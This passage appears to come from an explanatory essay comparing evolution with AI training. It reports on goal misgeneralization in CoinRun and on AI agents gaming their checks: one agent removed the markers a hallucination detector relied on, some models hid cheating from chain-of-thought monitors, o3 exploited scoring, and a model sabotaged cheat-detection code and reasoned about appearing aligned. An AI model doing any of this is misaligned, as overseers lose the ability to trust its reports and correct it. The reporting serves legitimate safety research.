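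The system borrows a good deal from Lehman and Stanley, but it still pursues a goal, because an agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its benchmark score. It also favours agents that have been copied less often, whereas novelty search favours candidates whose behaviour is unusual. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could invent its own tasks, and so escape a single objective. The archive has no close counterpart in nature, because a natural population cannot go back to an extinct ancestor and try again. Lenski's group can do this with its frozen samples.

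Later systems have changed the method of selection. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole family of descendants is. This is a sensible response to the problem of stepping stones, and it makes the score more like biological fitness over several generations. Another successor, Hyperagents, also lets the agent rewrite the procedure for making changes, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes. Zhang and colleagues had not let their agents change the selection procedure, mainly to save computing power.

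The researchers also report a case in which an agent gamed one of their checks. The language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output, such as a successful test, without having run the tool. The researchers set the system to reduce this, and to detect it they had the program add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

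One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes, but it had removed the markers, so the check had nothing left to detect. It did this against its instructions and without access to the checking code, which the researchers had hidden. Such cases were more frequent when they left the code visible.

This is a clearer case than the stories from 2018, because the search worked through a language model that could read what its designers wanted, and the exploit still happened. The fault is still in the measure, since the agent did what scored well, and one such agent is not enough to show a lasting wish to deceive. The researchers caught the exploit by reading the changed code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, self-improvement could make the omission worse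 with every generation.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Illustrating the alignment lesson requires a different kind of experiment, in which the measure is right but the system still learns to pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) provided the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The agent gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else.

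During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent was rewarded equally for reaching the coin and for going right. When Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. They also tested whether it might be heading for the wall beside the coin, and their results favoured "go right".

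They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from incompetence. Their definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new conditions, that it is pursuing some goal or that it is following fixed responses that serve none. If its reward is low and the first explanation makes its behaviour more probable, the goal has misgeneralized. Suppose a controller without a goal would complete a difficult new level once in 1,000 attempts, while an agent with one of ten plausible goals would do so once in ten. Completing the level then favours the first explanation by 100 to 1, and if the agent ran past the coin on the way, its goal was probably something other than the coin.

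This definition concerns behaviour, so a network can meet it without being what Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimizer, a network that contains a goal and uses it to plan.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games:

- An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, in 89% of 102 cases.
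- In the third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

The agent that collected keys is the closest to the human case, because keys helped it do what training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues make the comparison with evolution themselves. They think proxies are often easier to learn than the real objective because they are simpler or turn up more often. For example, an animal gets feedback about food several times a day but hardly ever about how many grandchildren it has.

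CoinRun also avoids Pope's objection that ancestral and modern humans are like two separately trained systems, because its agent is a single system that had finished training before researchers moved the coin.

The agent's behavior also depended heavily on the training conditions. When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent then found them wherever they were. The equivalent for the foragers' sweet tooth would be putting sucralose into a few ancestral meals, an experiment nobody can do with human evolution.

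Variety was less effective in the maze. The researchers let the cheese appear in a gradually larger area around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. The amount of variety needed therefore depends on the task, and the engineer has to know which features to vary.

The CoinRun agent also didn't ignore the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the trained agent missed it less often. *CoinRun* (2023) puts the advantage of this kind of trained agent at 3.63%, and suggests that it could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The same paper describes a method, ACE, whose agent learned to go for the coin in the new levels without any reward information there. It may therefore be possible to correct a wrong goal after training, at least in a game where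 the possible goals are few and easy to tell apart.

### Language models and their scores

Large language models are a harder test, because they learn about people's intentions from text before anyone trains them on a reward. In 2025 several groups studied the effects of training them with rewards from automatically graded programming tasks.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that had learned in training to pass tests without solving the problems. It wrote out its reasoning before acting, and sometimes stated that it was about to cheat. A second, weaker model that read this reasoning detected 95% of the main kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the model for writing down such plans. After enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning.

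Ofria had seen much the same with his digital organisms. In both cases, penalizing the visible sign removed it. The experiment also provides a written record of the reasoning during training, which no animal could provide, and shows how training on that record can make it unreliable.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a larger and more general set. METR pointed out that the model could see how the scoring worked in the first set. The difference suggests that the model's cheating depends on the opportunity and is not a fixed habit. It also means that a low rate of cheating on one set of tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

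Neither result shows that the model pursues a high score for its own sake. A model might have learned particular tricks that raised its score in training, or it might have learned to look for whatever the scorer rewards. Like the two agents in Hubinger and colleagues' maze, these two models would behave differently only in unfamiliar cases.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately created a model of the second kind. They trained it on invented documents describing odd biases in the scoring systems used to train chatbots, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit many of these biases but left some out. The model exploited those too, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was trained on. Three of four teams that examined the model without knowing how it was trained worked out what it was doing. The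 experiment shows that a language model can have such a goal and that auditors can sometimes find it, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one, because the researchers put the goal there.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model information about ways to exploit programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do things the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on the code for their own research project, it tried to weaken the code's ability to detect cheating in 12% of attempts. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

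The human sweet tooth gives no reason to expect this sabotage, because sweetness had gone along with energy, whereas sabotage had never gone along with a reward in the model's training. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat also do other bad things, and that training it to cheat strengthened the whole pattern. Natural selection had no comparable record of human behaviour to work from.

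Another of the group's results points the other way. When the training instructions said that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much but largely stopped the other bad behaviour. If it had learned to value its score, the wording should have made little difference, since the reward was the same. What it learned seems to have depended on whether the cheating was allowed in that context. This is encouraging because engineers can change the context, but they had to know about the cheating before they could describe it as allowed.

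Ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still behaved badly when it worked on longer tasks by itself. More varied safety training helped, as more varied levels had helped in CoinRun. MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately taught the model about the exploits and picked tasks where they would work, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often ordinary models sabotage research.
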